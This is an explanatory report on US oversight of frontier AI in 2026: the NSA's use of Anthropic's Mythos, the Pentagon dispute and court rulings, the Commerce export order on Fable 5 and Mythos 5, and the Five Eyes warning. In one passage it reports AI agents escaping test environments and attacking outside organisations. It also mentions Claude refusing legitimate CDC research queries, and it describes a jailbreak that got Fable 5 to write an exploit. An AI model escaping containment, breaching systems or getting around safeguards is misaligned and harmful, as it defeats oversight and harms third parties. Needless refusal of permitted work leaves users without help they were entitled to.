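In May 2026, the US government did not seem to be holding up the release of new AI models. The Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* reported that officials "are not blocking releases", but that their reviews might affect when and how new models came out. The best-known delay was that of Mythos Preview, which Anthropic itself decided to keep from the public.

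VandeHei (2026) gave a very different account in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, published by Axios on 6 December. He wrote that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and occasionally slows them down, and that the administration has "rejected or pulled back several models". He compared this to "a secret regulatory regime" and did not know why officials kept it quiet.

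If VandeHei is right, the voluntary scheme has become something close to the licensing system that Trump's order prohibits. But his claim about rejected models is very thinly sourced. It is one sentence long and gives no model, company, date or source, not even an anonymous official. He says only that his insights came from a week in Washington and San Francisco. He is much more specific about encryption research in the same article, where he names three companies. "Rejected" is also ambiguous. Officials might have asked a developer to delay a launch, told it to strengthen a safeguard first, or merely declined to use the model themselves, and only the first two would amount to regulation.

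The claim is still plausible. The NSA has had the authority to label models since June, companies have reasons to please it, and a developer that had agreed to wait would probably not say so publicly. Developers could resolve much of the doubt without revealing secrets by publishing the date they submitted each model for testing and whether the government asked for a delay.

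## The NSA's use of Anthropic's Mythos model

The NSA is also a customer of the developers whose models it tests. In April 2026, Axios reported that the agency was using Mythos Preview, Anthropic's strongest hacking model at the time. The NSA is part of the Pentagon, which had declared Anthropic a supply chain risk about six weeks earlier. By June, Anthropic engineers were reportedly working at the NSA, which was using the model to attack foreign networks and protect its own.

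### The contract dispute

American intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and from March 2025 they had a special version called Claude Gov. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes how the relationship broke down. The Pentagon vetted Anthropic for 18 months before clearing it for top-secret work, and in July 2025 awarded it a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

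Pentagon users had looser terms than ordinary customers. By January 2026 they could use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence, collect some kinds of intelligence and carry out offensive hacking. Anthropic still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and "lethal autonomous warfare", which roughly means weapons that kill without a human decision. It had no technical way to enforce these limits and could not directly see what the Pentagon did with the model. Claude Gov gives prompts a risk score, but Anthropic cannot read the scores and the scoring software cannot block anything.

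In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its remaining restrictions but not those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing, and that existing law did not anticipate what AI could do with information about Americans.

On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, gave Amodei three days to agree. Otherwise he would declare Anthropic a supply-chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without restrictions. These threats seem contradictory, since the first treats Claude as too risky to use and the second treats it as essential. Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day Donald Trump told every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with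 the company.

Hegseth made the formal designation on 3 March. Three days later the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). That period ended on 2 September, but Vincent's *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026) reported on 11 September that the Pentagon had not finished moving its classified work to other models.

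### Two laws and two courts

The government normally reserves the supply-chain label for companies with ties to foreign adversaries. Hegseth applied it to Anthropic under two laws, which required challenges in different courts. Anthropic filed both cases on 9 March.

| | Defence procurement law (Title 10) | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. |
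| First ruling | Blocked the government's measures, 26 March | Refused to suspend the designation, 8 April |
| Main ruling | Unlawful, 27 August | Lawful, by 2–1, 25 September |
| Must the supplier have a bad motive? | Yes | No, according to the majority |

In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it. The Pentagon's only justification was a four-page memo written after two of the three measures Anthropic was challenging. The memo relied mainly on the claim that Anthropic had secret access to its models after delivery. By the time of the ruling, the government had backed away from this claim and conceded that Claude was technically no riskier than other AI models whose workings nobody fully understands.

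The Washington judges did not dispute Lin's conclusions but thought that the 2018 law required less. For them the question was "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it," according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The majority found it reasonable to fear that Anthropic might design Claude to refuse military tasks that the Pentagon considered legitimate. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, writing that the law did not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions," as Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* reports.

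The majority's evidence was fairly weak. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) says it included Claude's refusal to answer researchers at one agency, apparently the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which had been using the ordinary commercial model. Lin found that Anthropic had promptly helped to fix the problem. The court also relied on evidence that Anthropic had said a possible military operation would break its terms. This evidence is more serious, and it seems to conflict with Amodei's public statement that the company had never objected to particular operations.

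On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026)). Former officials, including the former CIA director Leon Panetta, supported the request (Foretek's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic* (2026)). The government opposed it on 18 November, and two days later the court had not decided. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought the court would probably agree to rehear the case because it had reversed three major rulings that had favoured the executive since 2018, though three cases are limited evidence for a prediction.

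For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems and stop contractors from using it in Pentagon work. Contractors can use Claude for other customers, and the Washington ruling does not bar civilian agencies from buying it. On 20 November Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, still called Anthropic "definitely" a supply-chain risk, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). He said the Pentagon was not using Claude for war or supply-chain work. That does not establish whether the NSA still uses Mythos.

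### The restricted release

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, the day before the appeals court refused to suspend the designation. It started Project Glasswing, which gives selected organisations access to the model so that they can find and fix weaknesses in their own software before attackers have a similar tool. It did not sell the model to the public.

The first partners included Amazon, Apple, Google, JPMorgan Chase, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. About 40 organisations had access later in April, and reports from late May and June put the number at 150 to 200, in about 15 countries. According to IBTimes UK's *Reporters Debunk Anthropic Mythos NSA Breach Claims*, partners paid $25 per million tokens they sent to the model and $125 per million it generated. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos.

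A restricted release gives defenders a head start, but Anthropic decides which defenders get it. A bank with access could check its systems months before a smaller rival or a hospital. The restriction also depends on the partners' security, and an unauthorised group got into Mythos Preview through a contractor within weeks.

### How good Mythos is at hacking

Anthropic said that Mythos Preview had found thousands of unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers. One had survived for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The CyberSec Guru's *The Mythos/NSA Breach Claim* (2026) casts doubt on this example because other websites mention a 17-year-old flaw in a different system, FreeBSD. But a model that found thousands of flaws could easily have found both.

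Attackers also need to exploit the flaws they find, and Mythos improved more clearly at this. In one Anthropic test on Firefox flaws, Mythos Preview produced a working attack 181 times, while the company's previous best model did so only twice in several hundred attempts.

Britain's AISI tested the model independently and judged it substantially better at cyberattacks than any it had tested before, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government test* (2026). Mythos Preview was the first model to complete AISI's simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, succeeding in three of ten attempts. Nobody was defending the simulated network, so the result doesn't show that Mythos could take over a well-defended one.

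Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in June and concluded that Mythos was about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting flaws, but that its practical advantage in finding them was unclear. The same month, more than 100 security specialists wrote to the government that Anthropic's Mythos models were "quite good" at both tasks but "not uniquely good" (SecurityWeek's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Found Vulnerabilities in Classified US Government Systems, Official Says*). They wanted the government to lift restrictions on the models, so they had a reason to play down the danger. But Epoch AI's estimate also suggests that Mythos's lead was months rather than years, which limits how long a restricted release can protect anyone.

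### Tester, defender and attacker

Two sources told Axios in April that the NSA was using Mythos Preview, according to The Decoder's *The NSA is using Anthropic's most powerful AI model Mythos*. The agency reportedly used it mainly to look for weaknesses in its own systems. In June the *Financial Times* reported offensive use as well. According to The Decoder's summary of that report, *Anthropic's Mythos model is reportedly powering NSA offensive cyber ops*, Anthropic had placed about half a dozen engineers at the NSA to adapt the model and support its use, and the agency could use it to break into Chinese or Iranian networks. It is unclear whether the engineers take part in operations. The Pentagon had exempted the NSA from its ban.

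The NSA therefore has three roles: it selects models for testing under Trump's June order, protects American national-security systems and breaks into foreign ones.

These roles can conflict. The NSA benefits as an attacker from having a hacking model that its targets can't use to find and fix their own weaknesses, and as a tester it can influence whether the public gets that model. An official who recommended delaying its release might be worried about criminals, want to preserve the agency's advantage, or both. There is no public evidence that the NSA has delayed a model for its own benefit, but outsiders would have no way to find out.

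Defence and attack are even harder to separate, because they can start with the same work. Suppose the NSA asks Mythos to examine a make of firewall that protects its own network, and the model finds a way through. If an Iranian ministry uses the same firewall, the NSA has also found a way into the ministry's network. The NSA can tell the manufacturer, whose fix will protect everyone who installs it, including the Iranians. Or it can protect its own network privately and keep the flaw secret for use in an attack. It would make the same request to Mythos and get the same answer in either case.

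Anthropic may not know which the agency chose. If the NSA's version of Mythos works like Claude Gov, the company can't see the agency's requests. The engineers at the NSA presumably see more, but they would need clearances, and secrecy rules would stop them from telling most of their colleagues. A company that sells a model for defence in practice relies on the customer's word about how it is used. However, Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon allowed offensive hacking, so the NSA would not have had to hide it from the company.

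The signals-intelligence agencies of the other Five Eyes countries also combine spying with cyber-defence. British intelligence had access to Mythos Preview through AISI, and the public doesn't know what it used the model for.

The NSA and Anthropic also depend on each other in ways that could weaken both. The agency helps protect Anthropic from foreign thieves, and in September it publicly backed the company's complaints about Chinese distillation. Anthropic supplies one of the agency's tools. A company in that position has a reason to keep quiet if it learns that its customer has misused the tool. The agency has a reason to protect its suppliers better than it protects a developer that refuses to sell to it.

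### What Senator Warner said

On 11 June 2026 Senator Mark Warner, the Intelligence Committee's vice-chair, recounted a conversation with General Joshua Rudd, the head of both the NSA and the military's Cyber Command. According to Warner, Rudd said that Mythos had needed only hours, not weeks, to break into "almost all of our classified systems".

Warner was describing an authorised test in which American agencies used Mythos to look for weaknesses in their own systems. On 23 June an unnamed US official gave the Associated Press a more modest account, which SecurityWeek published. The official said Mythos had identified some vulnerabilities within hours, but that this did not mean it had exploited them in that time.

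*The Economist* quoted the remark on 14 June, and social media users presented it as confirmation that the NSA had been breached. According to Straight Arrow's *No, the NSA wasn’t hacked by AI. Here’s what actually happened*, Shashank Joshi, who wrote the article, then said that taking the quotation literally would be a mistake and that he should have added caveats. He thought the result must have depended on other tools and very particular conditions. Joshi later added that a US official had told him Warner misunderstood Rudd, who had used the phrase about hours and weeks when describing a test of internal networks.

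Security Affairs' *Anthropic’s Mythos AI broke into almost all NSA classified systems in hours* mistakenly describes Warner's remark as Senate testimony at an Intelligence Committee hearing. He was speaking at an open hearing of the Banking Committee. The Senate Banking Committee's *AI and the American Dream* (2026) lists four witnesses, from a trade association and three research organisations, so no NSA witness could have corrected him. The Security Affairs headline also changed "our classified systems", which could mean the whole government's, to the NSA's.

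IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Mythos AI Cracked 'Almost All' US Classified Systems in Hours* described an "alleged breach". Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's powerful Mythos AI reportedly breached almost all NSA classified systems* correctly called it a controlled evaluation, but suggested that it helped explain the government's order of 12 June restricting foreigners' access to Anthropic's models. Anthropic gave a different explanation, saying it understood that officials were worried about a way around the safeguards on Fable 5, the public version of Mythos.

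Nobody has published the facts needed to judge the test. The most important one is whether Mythos started inside or outside the target networks. Classified networks are normally separate from the internet, so the testers probably had to put the model inside them. If so, the result would show what an intruder could do after getting in, but an attacker in Beijing would still have to get in first. The public also doesn't know which systems the agencies tested, how much people helped the model, or whether anyone has fixed the flaws.

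Warner was arguing that the government should require tests of powerful models before release, so he had a reason to choose a striking example. He may still be right that tests should be required. Finding serious flaws in secret networks before an enemy does is one of the best uses an agency could make of a developer's model, even if it took days.

### Why Anthropic cooperates, and what its critics say

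Anthropic has never objected to military or intelligence work as a whole. In his February statement, Amodei accepted that the government, not private companies, makes military decisions. The company's two limits concern Americans' privacy and autonomous killing, so helping the NSA break into a foreign network violates neither. Anthropic can also argue that hostile states will soon have comparable models, and that American agencies should find weaknesses first.

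The company also had practical reasons. It told the appeals court that the designation could cost it hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Providing a model that the government badly wanted was a good way to repair the relationship. Amodei met White House officials about Mythos in April, and in June Trump said that he no longer considered Amodei a threat to national security.

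*The AI Nanny Joins the NSA*, by the satirical blogger therandomarchivist, mocks Anthropic for restricting what ordinary people can ask while helping the NSA with "digital burglary". Its serious complaint is that Anthropic objects to mass surveillance but helps an agency that Edward Snowden showed to be very good at it.

Anthropic's limit on mass surveillance covers only Americans, so it does not protect a German or Brazilian whose messages the NSA wants. It may not fully protect Americans either. When the NSA breaks into a foreign email provider, it can also get messages that Americans sent to people there, much as it does under Section 702. Anthropic might answer that this is foreign intelligence collection, which American law allows and regulates, and not mass surveillance of Americans. The distinction is fair, but Anthropic has to rely on the NSA to observe it.

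Anthropic's Pentagon terms allowed offensive hacking before the dispute began, so the critics are less convincing if they mean that the company has broken its own rules. A better criticism is that few of Anthropic's customers would have known that the terms allowed hacking, since the company's public argument with the Pentagon was about the two things it refused to do.

### The case for unrestricted lawful use

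The Pentagon argues that an elected government, constrained by law, should decide how the military uses its tools. Hegseth told Anthropic that no supplier would hold a veto over the department. A commander who relies on a model can't stop mid-operation to argue with its developer. The department told the court that people could die if Claude refused to cooperate.

Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, defends this position for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but argues that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty a supplier creates when it keeps control over lawful military uses. Michael made a similar point about contractors in November. Many develop weapons, he said, so a model they can't use for that work is a supply chain risk. He described Anthropic's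 terms as banning weapons development and battlefield management. These limits would be much broader than the two restrictions Lin found were still in dispute.

This is a strong argument for the Pentagon to buy from another company, but a poor one for telling contractors to cut all ties with Anthropic, including on work unrelated to the military. Lin agreed that the Pentagon could choose its own suppliers, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help it switch.

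The NSA's exemption further weakens the Pentagon's case. If officials feared that Anthropic would sabotage its models, they would hardly let it supply one to their most secretive agency or invite its engineers in. Michael gave a partial answer in May, when he called Mythos "a separate national security moment" because of its special ability to find and fix software flaws. The government could reasonably accept more risk for a tool it can't get elsewhere. But that means Anthropic was a manageable risk, as the company had said all along.

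A promise of "lawful use" also guarantees less than it seems to. Much of the law on intelligence is secret in practice, and PRISM was operating under court-approved rules when its exposure shocked the public. Anthropic objected that the law had not caught up with AI. If Congress wrote clear limits on AI surveillance, developers would have less reason to put their own into contracts.

### What other developers agreed to

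Hours after Trump's ban on Anthropic, OpenAI announced its own agreement for classified work. In July it said that its Pentagon contracts do not allow mass domestic surveillance, the directing of autonomous weapons or high-stakes automated decisions, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Those limits sound at least as strict as Anthropic's, so it is puzzling that the Pentagon accepted them.

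The wording of the contract probably explains it. The extracts OpenAI published around the time of the deal allowed the model to be used for all lawful purposes, but barred it from independently directing autonomous weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy required human control. The Pentagon writes its own policy, so it could loosen that limit without asking OpenAI. Anthropic wanted limits that would stay in place even if the policy changed.

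However, OpenAI said that it would keep control of its safeguards and involve staff with security clearances, which may be more useful than a strict promise if the supplier can't check whether it is kept. Sam Altman also said in March that the NSA and the Pentagon's other intelligence agencies would not use OpenAI's services under that agreement without a further change to the contract.

Other companies seem to have asked for fewer limits. xAI reportedly agreed to allow any lawful use in February. Google reportedly did the same in April, in a contract that discouraged domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons without proper human oversight but gave the company no veto over the government's decisions. With several suppliers willing to accept such terms, Anthropic has little chance of imposing its limits on the whole Pentagon. It had more bargaining power with the NSA, which specifically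 wanted Mythos, but its terms there already allowed the hacking.

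## The Five Eyes statement of June 2026 and US limits on foreign access

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including those from the closest US allies, from using two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. At the time, the NSA was reportedly using Mythos 5's predecessor, Mythos Preview, against foreign networks. Ten days after the order, cyber-security chiefs from all the Five Eyes countries told business leaders to prepare for what advanced AI could do to them, and to use AI in their own defence.

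### What the statement said

*The AI shift in cyber risk* (2026) is a three-page statement from the Five Eyes cyber security agencies to boards and executives. Its six signatories are the heads of the cyber centres of Australia (Stephanie Crowe), Canada (Rajiv Gupta), New Zealand (Catriona Robinson) and Britain (Richard Horne), along with David Imbordino for the NSA and Nick Andersen for CISA. None of them runs a security service, unlike the chiefs who met at Stanford in 2023.

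The Five Eyes statement said that frontier models "are anticipated to exceed current industry expectations" and would transform both attack and defence. It added, "The timeline is not years, it is months." It did not explain who anticipated this, what industry expected or how many months it meant. It cited no incident, test or intelligence, and named no model or company. Some of the evidence may have been secret, but the statement could at least have cited AISI's published tests of Mythos Preview.

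Some of the coverage went much further than the agencies had. Britské listy's *AI modely, které dokáží svrhnout vlády a podniky* (2026), a Czech translation of an English press report, says the agencies warned that models able to bring down governments were only months away, but the statement contains no such warning.

The agencies asked companies to do five things:

1. Limit access to systems, and disconnect or isolate those that don't need outside connections.
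2. Install security updates faster, because AI shortens the time between the discovery of a flaw and the first attack.
3. Deal with old systems that their makers no longer support.
4. Restrict who can reach critical systems, and require strong login checks.
5. Rehearse the response to a break-in, on the assumption that one will happen.

They also urged companies to use AI to find flaws and spot unusual behaviour on their networks.

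No developer signed the statement, and there is no public sign that one helped to write it, but the agencies had learned about the models from developers. *Leaders of Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Call to Action* (2026), from New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre, adds that the centre was using frontier models, working with the companies that provide them and talking to vendors that had tested them. Britain's AISI had tested Fable 5 and Mythos 5 before their release. The forecast may therefore rest on the agencies' own experiments, on what developers told them, or on both. The forecast would be more convincing if the agencies had said which, because developers sell the defensive AI that the statement recommends.

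### The order of 12 June

Anthropic had released both models on 9 June. They share the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has strong safeguards and was for the public, while Mythos 5 has fewer and was only for selected partners in Project Glasswing. At 5:21 pm on 12 June, the company received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, requiring it to get a licence before giving either model to any foreign national anywhere, including its own foreign employees in the United States. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg report, says the letter threatened criminal and civil penalties.

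Lutnick used an "is-informed" letter, which the Commerce Department sends privately to tell a single company that it needs an export licence. The department has often sent these letters to companies exporting chips and chip-making equipment to China, according to Just Security. But applying one to an AI model was new. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two powers that Lutnick cited. One is a 2018 law that lets the department control emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a rule about exports that might reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia.

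Neither fit the order well. In 2009, 2011 and 2014 the department had advised companies that using software remotely is not an export if no code or technology is transferred, and most customers use Claude remotely. CNAS assumed that this was still the department's position when it proposed measures against distillation. The rule on military intelligence concerns particular countries, but the order applied equally to Canadian civilians and Chinese military officers.

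The letter said there was an unacceptable risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or another country of concern could obtain the models, Freifeld reported for Reuters. The letter gave no details. Officials told Anthropic they were worried about a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. Researchers at Amazon had prompted Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them.

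Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) plays down the discovery. The company gave the exploit task to eight other models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and all of them produced the same demonstration. If that is right, Chinese intelligence could already get everything the order withheld from a model made in China. Anthropic was defending its own product, but anyone with Amazon's report could repeat the test.

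Officials gave a different account. David Sacks, the White House adviser, claimed that Anthropic had refused to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, according to The Peak's *Anthropic model shutdown highlights Canadian tech risks*. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that the decision was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks and "wasn't based on a phone call" from Amazon's chief executive (S&P Global (2026)). He said that CAISI does such evaluations. The government has not published an evaluation, and a person close to Anthropic told Reuters that officials had tested Fable 5 and approved its release, which would mean they changed their minds within three days.

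An official could reasonably worry about even a minor jailbreak of Fable 5, because only its safeguards separated it from Mythos 5. But that would have been a reason to restrict Fable 5 for everyone, since an American criminal could use the same jailbreak. It was a poor reason to restrict Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards to bypass and was available only to vetted partners.

### Why Americans lost access too

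The order depended on citizenship, but Hyland-Wood, Perrin and Guihot point out in *The US government can shut off access to AI at will* that AI companies generally know only where a user is. Anthropic could not tell a Canadian in Texas from a US citizen there, so it turned off both models for everyone. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) accepts that a government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent legal process based on technical facts. The company said that if every developer had to withdraw a model over one narrow jailbreak, nearly all new releases would stop.

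On 14 June more than 80 security executives and experts, including some at Nvidia and Adobe, asked Lutnick and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, to lift the order. They wrote that it had "taken the best models away from defenders", according to Cybersecurity Dive. Some of them probably wanted their own tools back, but they were right about the immediate effect, because Glasswing partners had to stop using Mythos 5 to find flaws in their software.

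Two Democrats and two Republicans in the House of Representatives wrote to Lutnick on 18 June. In their *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), they asked whether unrestricted models had the same abilities as the restricted ones, and whether the department had followed the consultation process in the 2018 law. Kessler later replied to similar questions that other departments do not necessarily review is-informed letters as they do licence applications. That explains how the department could act so quickly, but not why it restricted one company's models and left similar ones alone. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing that the department had exceeded its powers.

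### How the order ended

On 26 June, Lutnick relaxed the order in a second letter, which let "certain trusted partners" use Mythos 5. These were American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure. Their foreign employees and Anthropic's could use the model too. On 30 June, 18 days after the first letter, he withdrew the controls on both models, and Fable 5 was available worldwide again the next day.

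Anthropic restored Mythos 5 to the approved American organisations and said it was still working with the US government on access for other partners, including foreign ones. Foreigners no longer formally needed a licence, but they were still waiting for the government to agree to their access.

As concessions, Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99 per cent of the time, though it admitted that the classifier would also stop more harmless programming requests. It also promised to give the government earlier access to important new models, provide staff and computing power for testing, and share its threat intelligence reports before publication. Some of this continued earlier work, but the company made the promises while it was trying to get its best products back on sale, so it had a commercial incentive to make them.

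Lutnick reserved the right to bring back the licence requirement. Kessler told Congress that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow Trump's voluntary testing scheme. In late June, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the government's request, without needing a letter, though it said this should not become "the long-term default", according to Information Age's *Australia regains Anthropic's Fable AI but not Mythos*.

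Christopher Padilla, who ran export controls under George W. Bush, welcomed the withdrawal but wrote in a LinkedIn post quoted by CyberScoop that the administration's record showed the dangers of "ad hoc, transactional policymaking". His criticism is fair, because a developer could learn from the two letters that the government might restrict a model and later change its mind, but not what the model would have to do to cause either decision.

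### What the allies said, and what access they had

When the agencies issued their statement on 22 June, nobody could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5, although the US order targeted only foreigners, presumably including four of the statement's six signatories. The statement does not mention the order. Cyber agencies do not make trade policy, and the four allied chiefs could hardly criticise Washington in a document that two American officials also signed. But they were telling companies to defend themselves with AI just after one government had shown that it could remove the best tools overnight, so it would have been useful to advise having a second supplier.

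Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said on 14 June that nobody had done anything wrong yet, but "we will have done something wrong if we just accept this" (Bloomberg Government's *Carney Says Anthropic Ban Shows Risk of Relying on Big AI Models* (2026)). He wanted Canada to build more of its own technology and use a wider range of models.

Britain tried to get an exemption. A source close to Trump told *The Telegraph* that there was "zero chance" of one, according to The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban*. The government said less in public. On 16 June a minister told the House of Lords that Britain was in touch with Washington and that AISI was one of only a handful of organisations that had tested both models before release (Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026)). One member replied that AISI had found ways round the safeguards and that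 Anthropic had released the models anyway. The minister did not confirm or deny this. Anthropic says that no tester found a method that unlocked a wide range of hacking abilities. Early access gave Britain information and a chance to warn its companies, but no power to delay the release or keep the models available afterwards.

The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) said only that it was working with international partners and remained committed to its "longstanding collaboration" with the United States. In March, Australia had signed a memorandum with Anthropic in which the company agreed to share details of AI progress. The memorandum was not binding, and even a binding one could not have exempted an American company from a US export order.

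New Zealand's announcement of the joint statement did not mention the order either. *The kill switch is real*, a commentary published there by B2B News, objected that the country's cyber defenders relied on access that a foreign government could revoke "in an afternoon".

What the allied agencies lost is less clear. Canada's cyber centre gained access to Mythos Preview on 2 June, according to BetaKit's *Canadian government gains access to Anthropic's powerful Mythos model*, and Australia's government got it at about the same time. Anthropic said that the order did not affect its other models, so both may have kept Mythos Preview. In early July, however, Information Age reported that Australian agencies had not regained access to Mythos. Its report left unclear whether they had lost Mythos Preview or only the chance to use Mythos 5.

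Ministers from the five countries met in Sydney on 25 and 26 August and promised to work with industry on "enabling timely access to frontier models". The Australian Department of Home Affairs' *Five Country Ministerial 2026* (2026) adds that they discussed which model characteristics might call for extra government scrutiny. This was progress from the June order, which gave no criteria. But the ministers published no list of characteristics, and the United States did not promise to consult its allies before cutting off access again.

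Less than a week later, Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 without letting AISI test it first, although similar American organisations had done so. It was the first time AISI had not tested an Anthropic model before release, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, which cites the *Financial Times*. British officials feared a wider protectionist shift among American companies. That fear may be overstated, since nobody has shown that Washington was behind the decision, and AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra only the week before. Anthropic did not explain its decision, so British officials could not tell whether AISI would be able to test its future models before release.

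*Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a commentary from the British defence institute RUSI, points out that the European Union's AI Act gives regulators a published legal right to request information about general-purpose models and to evaluate them. A similar law in Britain or Canada would make it harder for a developer to exclude those countries' testers. It would not solve the problem that arose in June, because a company facing both an American export ban and a foreign demand for access would have to break one of the two laws or withdraw from the foreign market.

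### Whether the forecast came true

The agencies were predicting two different things: that models would improve faster than industry expected, and that this would transform attack and defence.

Their claims about the models were well supported. In July OpenAI revealed that an agent it was testing had escaped from a secure area and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Fortune (2026) reported that another company, Modal, knew of attempts by the same agent to compromise its users. ITPro reported that Anthropic also admitted its agents had escaped from test environments and breached outside organisations. OpenAI's August warning about Astra also supported the claims. Before 2026 few companies would have planned for a break-in by an AI agent that was being tested and had no human attacker directing it.

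These incidents show what the models could do, but not how criminals and hostile states were using them. The best-documented case of such use is still the 2025 Chinese hacking campaign that used Claude. It suggests that attacks had begun to change before the agencies made their forecast. To confirm the forecast, AI-assisted attacks would therefore have to become markedly more frequent or more damaging after June.

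Incident counts can mislead too. New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre handled three "highly significant" incidents in the first quarter of 2026, after none since the 2021/22 financial year. This rise came before the June forecast, so comparing 2026 with 2025 could make the forecast look more accurate than it was. Three incidents in a small country are also too few to establish a trend.

Counts of newly found software flaws are better evidence about defence than attack. Mozilla's work with Mythos raised the number of known flaws in Firefox and made the browser safer. A surge in such reports would support the agencies' claim that AI is changing defence, if companies fixed the flaws. To test the claim about attack, one would want to know how many flaws attackers had exploited, how soon after disclosure they did so, and how often investigators found that AI had done work the attackers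 could not have done themselves. The fairest single measure is probably the time between discovery and exploitation, because the agencies specifically expected it to shrink.

By December the forecast looked right about the models' abilities, but its prediction that attacks would be transformed looked much less certain. The forecast said "months" without giving an end date, so it can't be proved wrong for a while. June 2027 would be a reasonable deadline for judging it. Outsiders could do so properly if all five countries published comparable figures, for the years before and after the statement, on serious incidents and on the time from a vulnerability's disclosure to the first attack using it. The agencies already investigate many of these incidents and could publish totals without identifying victims.

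### Old advice for a new threat

Security specialists have recommended fast updates and strong logins for decades. The agencies acknowledged that the actions they recommended "are not new, but are now urgent". The British minister explained in the Lords that many basic precautions also make the new models less effective as weapons. A hacker who can't reach a system has trouble attacking it, even with AI. And if AI lets attackers exploit a published flaw in a day instead of a month, a company that updates its software every two weeks goes from fairly safe to exposed.

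That is a good answer to the criticism that the statement is unoriginal. RUSI worried that attention to frontier models would distract people from basic security, and the statement at least promotes it. However, updates cannot stop attacks on flaws that nobody has reported, so the advice to isolate systems and rehearse recovery matters more against those attacks.

Small firms have a harder time following the advice. Suppose a dental practice has an X-ray machine that runs on a computer its maker no longer updates. A new machine may cost more than the practice earns in months. Disconnecting the old one from the network is cheap but may prevent the manufacturer from servicing it remotely. The statement also tells leaders to give their "cyber leaders" authority and resources, but the practice has no one in that role.

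The agencies offer simpler help elsewhere. Britain's NCSC runs Cyber Essentials, a scheme for basic protections, and New Zealand's centre promised more guidance for businesses. The statement also says products should be secure when customers buy them, which would help the dentist most, but it puts no obligation on manufacturers. Britain's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which was before Parliament in June, would regulate managed service providers, the companies that run other firms' computer systems. Because one provider may look after hundreds of small firms, this could help them more than another warning to their owners.

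## Sharing software flaws that AI finds: the US coordination group

The Five Eyes agencies told companies to install security updates faster, but a program's makers can release an update only after they learn of a flaw and fix it. AI models now find so many flaws that the makers struggle to keep up. On 14 July 2026, the Trump administration launched Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse that collects reports of flaws found by AI, checks them and helps decide which to fix first. Trump had ordered its creation in the June executive order that also gave the NSA its role in testing models.

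### Who belongs to Gold Eagle

The Treasury manages Gold Eagle, with support from the Pentagon and CISA, the civilian cyber agency. The order also involves the national cyber director and the director of the NSA, according to Steptoe. The Treasury is an odd choice to lead a software project, though it may have been chosen because large banks were among the first users of Anthropic's Mythos. In Cybersecurity Dive's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026), specialists said the department lacked the necessary expertise and relationships.

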